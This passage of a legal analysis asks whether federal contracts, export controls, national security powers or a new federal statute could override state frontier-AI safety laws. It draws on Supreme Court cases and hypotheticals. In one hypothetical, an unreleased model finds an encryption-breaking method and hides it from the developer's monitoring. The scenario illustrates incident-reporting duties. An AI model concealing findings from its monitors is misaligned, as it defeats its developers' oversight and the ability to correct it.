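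Justice Samuel Alito's dissent focused on what a trial would involve. Fluor planned to blame the military for clearing Nayeb, so a jury might have to decide whether commanders had sensibly balanced security against winning Afghan support. Lawyers could demand sensitive documents and cross-examine officers. South Carolina's rules might require the court to apply Afghan law, because the injury happened in Afghanistan. Alito also feared that contractors would weigh a commander's orders against how a jury might judge those orders years later.

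The practical worries seem well founded, but they are a better argument for a statute that protects contractors than for a constitutional rule that covers a contractor accused of disobeying the military. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone* that Congress could pass such a statute, either for all combat work or only for contractors that followed specific commands.

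Alito's reasoning would matter to AI if a model failed while the military was using it in combat. A state inquiry into the failure could lead to the same questions about commanders' choices. But only three justices accepted his view, and even they would not treat every inconvenience as interference. Alito recalled that the Court had unanimously refused in 2012 to strike down an Arizona rule merely because it might bring federal immigration officers unwanted calls and emails.

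### "On the same terms as any private company"

In the passage of *Hencely* most useful to the states, Thomas wrote that, unless a statute provides otherwise, states can regulate and tax federal contractors "on the same terms as any private company", even if this indirectly burdens the federal government. During the Second World War, for example, the Court let Pennsylvania apply its minimum milk prices to a dairy that supplied soldiers on a military base. The Army paid more as a result, but Congress had not exempted the dairy.

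By this reasoning, a Pentagon contract would not exempt Anthropic or OpenAI from SB 53. Writing a safety framework may raise the price of a model, as milk regulation raised the price of milk, but the higher price would not excuse a company from complying.

Federal purchasing rules can override state law when they have a basis in statute. In *Paul v. United States* (1963), the Court held that California could not enforce its minimum prices on milk that the military bought for its troops with money appropriated by Congress. Federal regulations required military buyers to seek competitive prices, and California was controlling the price they were supposed to negotiate. A state AI law would be open to the same objection if it dictated what a federal agency could pay for a model or which supplier it could choose, but none of the three frontier laws does either.

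### Intergovernmental immunity

The federal government has stronger protection from state law than its contractors do. Under intergovernmental immunity, which goes back to Maryland's failed attempt to tax the national bank in 1819, a state may not regulate the federal government directly. For instance, California couldn't fine a federal laboratory that trained a frontier model and published no safety framework. A state also may not discriminate against the federal government or the companies it deals with.

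*United States v. Washington* (2022) shows how the ban on discrimination works. Federal contractors employ most of the people cleaning up the Hanford site in Washington state, which once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. In 2018 the state made it easier for them to get workers' compensation by presuming that their work had caused certain illnesses. The law covered people who worked at the site for the federal government, directly or through contractors, but not state or private employees there. The Supreme Court unanimously struck it down. Congress had let states apply their workers' compensation laws to federal sites, but it had not clearly allowed them to impose higher costs on federal contractors than on other employers.

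The frontier AI laws avoid this problem because they apply to any company above the same computing and revenue thresholds, whoever its customers are. California's exception for federal contracts treats contractors slightly better than other developers. A state that required safety reports only from companies that sold AI to the military would probably lose in court.

A state law that does not discriminate can still be unconstitutional if it takes control of a federal operation. In 2019 California banned private detention centres. The federal immigration agency relied almost entirely on private companies to detain people in the state, so the ban would have forced it to change how it operated there. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the full Ninth Circuit held 8–3 that the ban probably violated the Supremacy Clause as applied to the centres the agency used. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen reasoned that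 California would in effect override a federal decision to use contractors.

*Hencely* makes that ruling somewhat harder to defend, since Thomas repeated that contractors are not federal agencies and can't claim the agencies' immunity. But a law that closes the only facilities an agency uses does more than raise its costs. The closest AI equivalent would be a state ban on selling models to the military. A law that requires developers to publish a report, by contrast, leaves the agency free to buy the model and use it as it likes.

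Federal law is a little more likely to override New York's and Illinois's disclosure filings, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without one. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a builder who had started work on an air force base without a state contractor's licence. Federal officials had already decided that the builder was fit for the job, and the licence requirement would have let Arkansas review their decision. A developer could cite *Leslie Miller* if New York tried to stop it from delivering a model to a federal agency. However, Arkansas judged a builder's competence before granting a licence, while New York and Illinois ask mainly for names, addresses and a fee. The two states would do best to collect the daily penalty and not try to block the delivery.

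### Buyer or regulator?

Courts sometimes ask whether a government is acting as an ordinary customer or using its purchases to control how companies behave elsewhere. The two main Supreme Court cases concern limits on states. Wisconsin refused for three years to buy from any company that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Court held that federal labour law preempted this policy because Wisconsin was adding its own punishment to the federal ones, not trying to get better goods or lower prices.

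In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), a Massachusetts authority cleaning up the harbour required its contractors to accept an agreement with the building unions that ruled out strikes. The Court allowed this, again unanimously, because a private owner of a large project might well want the same agreement to keep the work on schedule. The requirement covered only that project.

Neither case gives the federal government any power to displace state law through its purchases, but both are still useful for AI because the same distinction can reveal federal overreach. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit relied on *Gould* to strike down President Bill Clinton's order barring agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Federal labour law let companies replace strikers, and the president could not use federal contracts to take that option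 away.

Suppose the White House told agencies to buy only from AI developers that published no safety framework in any state. *Reich* would not settle whether the order was lawful, since no federal statute gives developers a right to publish frameworks. But the order would regulate how a company runs its whole business, and the White House would have to show that Congress had authorised it. The main purchasing statute lets the president set policies for an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit held that the statute probably did not let President Joe Biden require contractors' workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, but later vacated its ruling because the requirement had ended.

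Even a lawful order of this kind would not preempt SB 53. Developers would have to choose between federal contracts and compliance with state law, and California could still fine a developer that chose the contracts.

### The current federal rules on buying AI

Most of the current rules come from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money. On April 3, 2025, it issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. These replaced the previous administration's memoranda, as the Department of Energy (2026) explains in a letter on AI purchasing.

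A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed on December 11, 2025, the day President Donald Trump signed his order against state AI laws. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) directs agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles: truthfulness when users ask for facts, and political neutrality. Russell Vought, the office's director, exempted national security systems but encouraged the agencies that run them to follow the principles where practicable. The memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends it.

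Under M-26-04, an agency must ask every supplier of a language model for its acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card describing the product and its risks; user guidance; and a way to report biased answers. The cards overlap with the transparency reports that the states require. An agency that wants more information can ask what the supplier changed in the model because of rules made by any government other than the federal one. That question would cover changes made for a state, and it is based on the assumption that suppliers may be following other governments' rules.

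Vought also advises agencies to avoid, where possible, requiring suppliers to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights. This limits what agencies demand but does not stop suppliers from publishing anything. His memorandum expressly excludes agencies' rules on how anyone outside government uses AI, so it is hard to present as a national AI policy that displaces state law.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has written a standard clause for AI purchases. It published drafts for comment in March and June 2026. The first draft covered AI in general, according to GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but the final version applies only when the government buys a language model or a product that relies on one. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a class deviation, which lets GSA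 depart from its own purchasing regulation before going through formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

The clause mainly protects government data, but it also requires a supplier to make "reasonable efforts" to train its model to give accurate and objective answers. The supplier must tell the government within seven days about a material change that significantly weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. The government can test the model for bias and safety and stop using it at any time. Will notes that most of the draft's references to "unbiased AI principles" disappeared after suppliers objected.

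None of these terms prevents a developer from publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident to a state. A developer can warn the federal government about a weakened safeguard within seven days and send New York an incident report within 72 hours. Two of the clause's provisions could still cause friction.

The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause takes precedence over a supplier's own policies and terms of service. A published safety framework could count as one of those policies. If the clause required something the framework ruled out, the developer would be contractually bound to do it but could still face a state penalty for breaking the framework. The developer could avoid this by amending the framework first.

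The other provision defines "Government Usage Context", which includes records of an agency's use of a model that reveal how the agency works. An incident report about a model used inside a federal agency might contain such records. The developer could often describe what the model did without saying what the agency was using it for. If it couldn't, the result would depend on exactly what the contract prohibited.

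### A contract that forbids a public report

Suppose the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) buys a new frontier model built for the agency to detect tax fraud. The contracting officer doesn't want to help people evade detection, so the contract forbids the developer from telling anyone outside the agency what the model is for, what restrictions apply to its use or how it performed in tests. None of this is classified, so no secrecy order applies. But all three states require the developer to publish a report on the model that covers its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of its catastrophic risk assessments.

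The developer should first try the state laws' redaction clauses, but they may not help. Tax enforcement doesn't fit neatly under trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a contract term is not itself a federal law. We assume here that redaction doesn't solve the problem.

In New York, the developer would then have to rely on *Boyle*, and it would have a good argument. The Court in *Boyle* recognised a special federal interest in how companies perform federal purchasing contracts. Here the agency required the secrecy that New York would punish, just as the military had required the outward-opening hatch. A court adapting the three conditions would ask whether the agency had approved a precise secrecy term, whether the developer had withheld only what that term covered, and whether it had told the agency about any dangers it knew of. A developer that hid an alarming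 test result from the IRS as well as the public would fail the last condition.

The developer would probably win, but *Boyle* concerned damages for a defective design, and the Supreme Court has not extended it to penalties under a state disclosure law. New York could also argue that the IRS contracted only for a model and not for confidentiality, although the contract's text suggests that it contracted for both. Even if the developer won, it could withhold only the details that the contract covered. It would still have to publish the rest of the report and its safety framework, and to report incidents as far as the contract allowed.

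Small changes to the contract would reverse the result. If the contract required the developer only to protect taxpayers' data, it would resemble the order for an air conditioner, because the developer could do that and still publish its test results. If the developer had put its own standard secrecy terms into the contract and no official had considered them, the first of *Boyle*'s conditions would be hard to meet.

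The contract might instead allow publication with the agency's approval. Under *Mensing*, a generic drug maker that needed federal permission to change its label did not have to ask for it. But the restriction in *Mensing* came from federal drug law, while *Boyle* and *Hencely* depend on what the government told the contractor to do. A developer that never asked for approval could not easily show that the IRS had ordered it not to publish.

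In California, the developer could rely on SB 53's exception for federal contracts that strictly conflict with the act. A judge would compare the contract with the reporting duty and excuse the developer from publishing anything that would break the contract. The judge would not have to identify a special federal interest or decide whether *Boyle* applies to disclosure laws. It might not matter who drafted the secrecy term, which gives developers a reason to ask agencies for broad ones. If the contract allowed publication with approval, though, the word "strictly" suggests that the developer would have to request it.

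Illinois has no such exception, so the analysis would start as it does in New York. From 2028, Illinois will also require the developer's yearly auditor to see unredacted documents, but the contract forbids showing the test results to anyone outside the IRS. The simplest solution would be for the IRS to let the auditor read the results under a confidentiality agreement. If the IRS refused, the developer would have to rely on *Boyle* again to withhold them from the auditor.

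## Could export controls or national security powers override state AI laws?

Export controls and secrecy laws apply to a developer even if it sells nothing to the government. They could excuse it from a state duty to disclose information that federal law forbids it to share. Such conflicts should be rare, because the state frontier AI laws require little technical detail and export controls don't normally restrict what Americans tell each other inside the United States.

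### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power to control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises most of that power through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter looks up its product on BIS's control list, then checks whether the destination, recipient or intended use requires a licence. Wilfully exporting without a required licence is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

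"Technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An engineer in San Francisco could therefore break the law by showing a foreign colleague a file. US permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

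The regulations exclude most published information, an exception that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links to the First Amendment. Unclassified technology generally counts as published once anyone can get it and share it freely, for instance from an open website. A developer therefore doesn't need a licence for foreigners to read a safety framework on its public site. The exclusion doesn't cover a confidential report to a state official, because the report isn't published.

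### Model weights on and off the control list

BIS first put model weights on the control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, and companies had until May 15 to comply, according to GAO. The rule used the same threshold as the state laws, 10^26 computing operations, but exempted many models above it. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg said the rule did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, or closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could also export controlled weights to most destinations without a licence.

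The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally repealed most of it, including the entry for model weights, in a rule of November 19, 2026. The new rule mainly restricts advanced chips for data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

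The control list now has no entry specifically for model weights, but BIS can still require a licence for a particular model, as it did in June 2026.

### The order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. After two weeks, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions, and he later withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

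Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that such a letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Unlike a policy statement, it binds the company that receives it, so a valid letter could displace a conflicting state duty.

This letter's validity is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS had issued three opinions, the first in 2009, treating remote use of software as outside export controls. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to cover remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't. Lutnick also relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but his order applied to every foreign national.

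The Commerce Department's best response is that access to a model gives away the technology inside it, because a rival can train its own model on thousands of the first model's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with compiled software, which a skilled person can sometimes turn back into source code. But the regulations control the release of source code, not compiled software, to foreign nationals in the United States. Rozenshtein offers the department a narrower argument, that an answer containing the instructions for a cyberweapon may itself be controlled technology. This is more convincing, but it justifies blocking only dangerous answers, rather than a whole model, unless the developer's filters don't work.

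A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the statute that usually governs lawsuits against agencies, so a challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Even a fully valid letter would not have excused Anthropic from SB 53, because no state frontier law requires a developer to offer its model to anyone. Anthropic could have kept Fable switched off and still published its framework. Export controls would matter a little more in Illinois from 2028, when an outside auditor must see unredacted documents. If those documents contained controlled technology, the developer might need a licence to show them to the auditor's foreign staff. It could avoid needing one by choosing an auditor that assigned only US citizens and permanent residents to the work.

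### *Crosby* and the Burma sanctions

A challenger might instead argue that state AI laws interfere with foreign policy, where courts are more willing than usual to find that state law obstructs a federal purpose. The leading modern case is *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). In June 1996, Massachusetts largely barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions to press Burma's military government on human rights.

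The federal sanctions were milder and more flexible. Congress cut off most aid, let the president ban new American investment and told him to work with other countries on a common strategy. He could also suspend any sanction if he thought it harmed national security. Massachusetts penalised foreign companies as well as American ones, and existing business as well as new investment. The European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization about the state law.

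All nine justices agreed that federal law preempted the Massachusetts law. Justice David Souter reasoned that Congress had given the president control over economic pressure on Burma so that he could bargain with its government. If Massachusetts kept its penalties regardless of what Burma did, the president would have "less to offer and less economic and diplomatic leverage". The law was preempted even though the state shared Congress's goal. Souter left open whether the presumption against preemption applies in such a case, because he thought the conflict was clear enough to overcome it.

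### *Garamendi* and Holocaust-era insurance

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is the more worrying precedent for California, because in that case the Supreme Court struck down a disclosure law. Many European insurers had never paid out on policies held by Jews whom the Nazis murdered or robbed. In 1999 California ordered insurers doing business in the state to publish details of policies they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. An insurer that refused would lose its licence.

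President Bill Clinton had taken a different approach in a 2000 agreement with Germany. The German government and German companies promised 10 billion marks for victims of the Nazis, and insurance claims would go through a voluntary international commission. In return, the United States promised to discourage lawsuits and state penalties against German companies. The Court held five to four that California's law conflicted with that policy. Souter wrote that California was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves." The Court found this conflict even though the agreement did not mention preemption.

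Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that California wanted only information and that nothing in the agreement addressed state disclosure laws. She would have required the president to speak clearly before his foreign policy could displace state law. Justices John Paul Stevens, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas joined her dissent. Thomas is the only member of that Court still serving, and his later opinions suggest that he would now be at least as reluctant to expand *Garamendi*.

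The Court read *Garamendi* narrowly in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), when it refused to let a memorandum from President George W. Bush override Texas's rules on criminal appeals. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Garamendi* and similar cases concerned "a narrow set of circumstances", namely agreements with foreign governments to settle private claims. Presidents had made such agreements for about two centuries with Congress's knowledge. No comparable tradition let a president set aside "neutrally applicable state laws" by memorandum. Bush also could not rely on the treaty behind his memorandum, because it was an international promise that Congress had not turned into domestic law.

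### Is a safety report like a sanction?

The Massachusetts law failed because a president would have had to work around its sanction on a foreign government. The state AI laws impose no such sanction. They penalise a developer for failing to publish or report, whichever countries it deals with. A state law that fined developers for selling models to Chinese companies would be closer to *Crosby*. BIS already decides which exports to China to allow, and a state could not easily justify adding its own penalties.

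A challenger could adapt *Crosby*'s reasoning about leverage. Suppose the president wanted to offer China regular information about American developers' safety testing in exchange for the same information about Chinese developers. California already makes American developers publish some of that information, so the president would have less to trade. That may be a real loss, but Congress had given the president the bargaining tool at issue in *Crosby*, while no statute gives the president control over what AI developers disclose.

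A second argument for preemption relies on *Garamendi*. In June 2026 President Donald Trump chose a voluntary review for new frontier models, while the states impose penalties. This resembles the conflict in *Garamendi* between President Clinton's voluntary approach and California's harsher one. However, Clinton's approach was part of a bargain with foreign governments about events in Europe. Trump's order concerns how American companies work with their own government, and under *Medellín*, a president cannot turn that kind of preference into law by announcing it.

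If the president did agree with China that both countries would keep AI incidents confidential, a developer would have a much better case against the reporting duties. The developer would still have to explain why a secrecy agreement between governments resembles a settlement of private claims.

In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), the Ninth Circuit went further than the Supreme Court has by striking down a state law without finding a conflict with any particular federal policy. The California law gave victims of the Armenian genocide more time to sue insurers, and the judges thought its real purpose was to take a position on a foreign policy dispute. SB 53 is a safety law, the kind that states have long passed, and it takes no position on any foreign country. In 2020, a federal trial judge in California rejected the first Trump administration's claim that the state's carbon-market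 agreement with Quebec interfered with foreign policy, because the administration hadn't identified a clear policy that the agreement contradicted.

### An incident report with export-controlled details

An incident report would create the closest conflict with export controls. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model for its own security research. The model finds a practical way to break a common encryption method and hides this from the developer's monitoring. The developer concludes that the deception materially raised catastrophic risk, so all three states require a report. BIS's control list covers technology for building tools that defeat encryption, which might include a full description of the attack.

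The developer should first separate what the state requires from what BIS controls. SB 53 requires basic facts and a short, plain description, so the developer can write that an unreleased model found a serious weakness in widely used security software and hid it from monitoring. That would inform California of the incident without helping anyone build the attack, so it should need no licence.

The developer may want to include the method, or state officials may ask for it later. Sending controlled technology to an official in Sacramento who is a US citizen or permanent resident is not an export. The developer should still ask who will read the file and where the state will store it, because access by a foreign employee or storage on an overseas server could make the disclosure an unlicensed export.

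If the assigned official is a foreign national whose country is subject to the control, the state can give the file to someone else. Otherwise the developer can apply for a licence. Federal agencies have up to 90 days to decide most applications, far longer than any of the three states allows for an incident report. The developer can file the shorter report by the deadline and send the technical details later if it gets the licence.

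When a developer must publish a document, the state laws' redaction clauses let it remove material to comply with federal law. The impossibility defence fails at each of these stages because the developer can comply with both state and federal law. An export-control conflict would remain only if the state insisted on controlled details, sent them to a foreign national and refused every alternative. Even then, the developer could withhold just those details.

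### When the details are classified

Classification creates a harder problem because it restricts disclosure to Americans too. Under the executive order that governs most classified information, the government may classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. So a developer's private research does not become classified just because it is dangerous. But if the developer found the encryption attack while working for the National Security Agency (NSA), the details could well be classified, and disclosing classified information about codes is a federal crime.

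The short report would still work in most cases, since the developer can leave out the encryption method, the attack and the NSA's involvement. If state officials need more detail, some can get security clearances through a federal programme created in 2010. The NSA could approve a briefing for a cleared official at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Besides holding a clearance, the official must need the information for their work.

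Nuclear weapons are an exception to the rule that private research is not classified. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 the government used the act to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, even though the writer had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

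An AI model could generate Restricted Data without any government involvement. If a model gave a user expert help with a nuclear weapon and a catastrophe followed, the developer could report the incident to California but couldn't include the model's answer, and federal law would override a state demand for that answer.

The remaining conflict arises when a system's existence is itself secret, because any truthful incident report would reveal it. Federal law would excuse the developer from reporting the incident for as long as the system's existence remained secret.

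### The NSA's request to pause research

The encryption example is close to real events. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the federal government, kept their methods secret and said that the public faced no immediate threat.

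Officials had also asked the developers to stop. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) said it was unclear whether all of them had. A Reuters report the next day, carried in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The joint statement didn't mention a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

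A request of this kind doesn't preempt state law, however serious the reason for it. Congress has not given the NSA a general power to regulate private research, and these reports mention no legal order to stop. The companies may have agreed because they thought the NSA was right, or because they wanted to avoid stricter measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government should make such decisions.

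The pause doesn't seem to conflict with SB 53, since the act doesn't require cryptography research. The discoveries also didn't clearly require an incident report. The companies described no stolen weights, injuries or deception by a model, and a dangerous discovery during testing doesn't by itself require one.

A developer's own safety framework could create a conflict. Suppose the developer promised in its framework to test every new model's code-breaking ability before release, and the NSA then asked it to stop those tests. Releasing the model without the tests would break state law, and the NSA's request would not be a defence. The developer would have to delay the release or amend the framework first.

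The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see significant findings first. The Jerusalem Post says that Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Even if the NSA had a binding right to see findings first, a developer could probably tell the agency immediately and still report to the state within 72 hours. A rule that also barred the developer from telling anyone else would conflict with the state's reporting requirement.

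VandeHei reports that the NSA also reviews unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Such reviews could control releases very effectively without displacing any state law. If an official asked a developer to leave something out of a published report, the developer might be able to redact it on national security grounds under the state laws' redaction clauses, even without an order. Those clauses would not excuse it from filing a confidential incident report.

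### Which statutes could turn a request into an order?

The Export Control Reform Act is the most obvious basis for a binding order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require a licence before a developer shared code-breaking methods with foreign nationals, including those it employs. That might slow the research, but it would not stop American staff from continuing it or from reporting an incident to American officials.

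Classification law could go further if the government took over or funded the research, since it could then classify the results. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 reaches private work, but only when someone applies for a patent. In 1978 the NSA had the patent office impose a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, but it backed down after a public outcry. The Act does not reach methods that AI developers keep to themselves, because they file no patent application.

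The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreign countries and their nationals after declaring an emergency. Congress has barred presidents from using the act to control "informational materials", and AI models and their answers arguably qualify, according to the Harvard Law Review. The act also does not readily cover a report that an American company sends to an American state.

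The Defense Production Act of 1950 could displace a state penalty more directly. The president can use it to make companies put national defence orders ahead of other work. The act also provides that nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" that result from complying with an order under it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. For example, the Pentagon might use the act to demand a model within a week, before the developer could finish the tests it had promised in its framework or amend the framework. If California then sought a penalty for skipping the tests, the developer would have a strong defence in the statute's text.

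That protection depends on an actual order. Workers at a Tyson Foods pork plant in Iowa died after catching COVID-19 early in the pandemic, and their families sued. Tyson argued that the case belonged in federal court because it had kept the plant open at the federal government's direction. Trump had signed an executive order under the Defense Production Act to keep meat plants running. The Eighth Circuit disagreed with Tyson in 2021, finding that officials had encouraged the company to stay open but had not ordered it to. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to increase production, so the Act can support an order to deliver a model more easily than an order to stop research.

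## What would a new federal AI statute do to state laws?

Congress could displace all three state frontier AI laws with a single clause in a new statute. Some members proposed clauses in June and July 2026 that could do this, but the main bills now under consideration would let states keep stronger laws. The effect on any one state duty would depend on what the statute requires of developers, which state laws it expressly preempts and which it expressly saves.

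### How the clauses work together

A judge would first ask whether the wording of the express preemption clause covers the state duty. If it does, the duty is preempted even if developers could easily obey both laws. A savings clause can preserve some laws that the preemption clause would otherwise cover, such as fraud laws that apply to every business. A developer can still challenge a state law that survives both clauses, because under *Geier* an ordinary savings clause doesn't protect a state law that actually conflicts with the federal one.

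Suppose Congress requires developers to report serious incidents to a federal agency within ten days, and California requires a report to its own officials within three. California could keep its rule if the federal statute set a floor, which lets states impose stricter requirements. The rule would be preempted if the statute set a ceiling by forbidding any state reporting duty "in addition to or different from" the federal one. California could then at most enact the same duty with its own penalty for violations, since an identical duty is neither additional nor different.

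If Congress wrote neither clause, the judge would have to infer its intent. The state rule would probably stand, because a developer can obey both rules by reporting to California on day three. It might be preempted if Congress had chosen ten days for a reason that a shorter deadline would defeat, such as giving companies time to check an alarm before anyone acts on it.

A single federal statute can let states set stricter rules on one subject and bar them from doing so on another. The federal pesticide statute, for example, lets a state ban a pesticide but not require an additional warning on its label.

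### What federal approval did in *Monsanto v. Durnell*

The court based its decision in *Monsanto v. Durnell* on the rule against extra label warnings. The EPA first approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning in 1974, and it has since concluded several times that glyphosate, the active ingredient, is unlikely to cause cancer. It kept that view after an international cancer agency classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen. John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. He argued that Missouri law imposed no new requirement on Monsanto, because the federal statute already forbids selling a pesticide whose label omits a necessary warning.

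The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that comparison. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that it was drawn at "far too high a level of generality". Before the EPA registers a pesticide, it must decide that the label contains every necessary health warning. The manufacturer must use that label until the agency approves or requires a change. Kavanaugh therefore treated the approved label as the federal requirement, and concluded that a verdict requiring a cancer warning added to that requirement.

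He relied heavily on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which a patient sued the maker of a catheter that had ruptured in his coronary artery. The FDA had approved the device after reviewing its safety, and the maker couldn't change it without permission. The Court held that this approval imposed federal "requirements", which displaced additional state requirements under a preemption clause nearly identical to the pesticide clause.

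Some federal clearances do not block state-law claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared only as equivalent to an older device. In 2005 it let farmers pursue claims that a weedkiller had damaged their crops. Kavanaugh explained the 2005 decision by noting that the EPA had not reviewed whether the product worked. On his reasoning, a federal AI regulator that tested a model only for cyber risks would not have decided what the developer should tell the public about biological risks.

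Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent relied on a provision that registration is never a defence to an offence under the pesticide statute. In 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label that didn't warn users that the product could leak, and a year later it penalised Monsanto for omitting that warning. Jackson reasoned that if an approved label can break federal law, the approval can't be the federal requirement, and a state may require any warning that the statute already requires. Kavanaugh replied that the provision covers only federal enforcement, and that the government had told the Court it doesn't punish companies for using approved labels, though the Monsanto penalty seems inconsistent with that assurance.

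In his separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas also questioned whether Congress may regulate how people use pesticides in their own gardens, and whether it may let an agency write rules backed by criminal penalties. A future AI regulator's rules could face similar objections about delegation. Congress could reduce that risk by putting the main duties in the statute itself.

The majority decided the case on the express preemption clause, so it did not reach Monsanto's separate argument that the company could not obey both federal and state law. Jackson would have rejected that argument, partly because the EPA had let manufacturers add cancer warnings without prior approval at least six times. *Durnell* therefore doesn't establish that federal approval of an AI model would displace state safety laws if Congress included no preemption clause.

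If Congress barred state requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones for safety frameworks, much of the effect on state laws would depend on how the federal agency regulated those frameworks. If the agency approved each framework and forbade changes, federal law would preempt almost any state requirement to add text. If the agency required frameworks to cover only a few topics and let developers write the text, states could still enforce duties that matched the federal list.

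### From a moratorium to federal standards

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. House Republican leaders then considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez (2025), who opposed both efforts in a report for the Center for American Progress. The moratorium would have displaced state laws while adding almost no federal rules, whereas the 2026 bills all add some.

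Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft combined federal duties on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports with a three-year ban on some state laws. Under the text quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, states could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft exempted generally applicable laws and laws on activities that occur once a model is deployed.

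Readers of the draft disagreed about how much state law it would preempt. In its *US Federal* commentary, the law firm DLA Piper expected many chatbot rules to survive but thought the draft could preempt the three frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data.

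In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expected a wider effect. The draft defined "development" as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing its training goals and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. No existing preemption clause uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles its meaning. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", but Bullock thought judges would probably look at what a state law does rather than how its drafters describe it.

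He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that California couldn't use a ban on selling certain pork to control how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, the draft might displace a child safety law for chatbots if companies could comply only by retraining their models. It would almost certainly displace a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Few members of Congress would want to defend that result, but a clause written with safety frameworks in mind can reach that far.

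### The July FRONTIER Act

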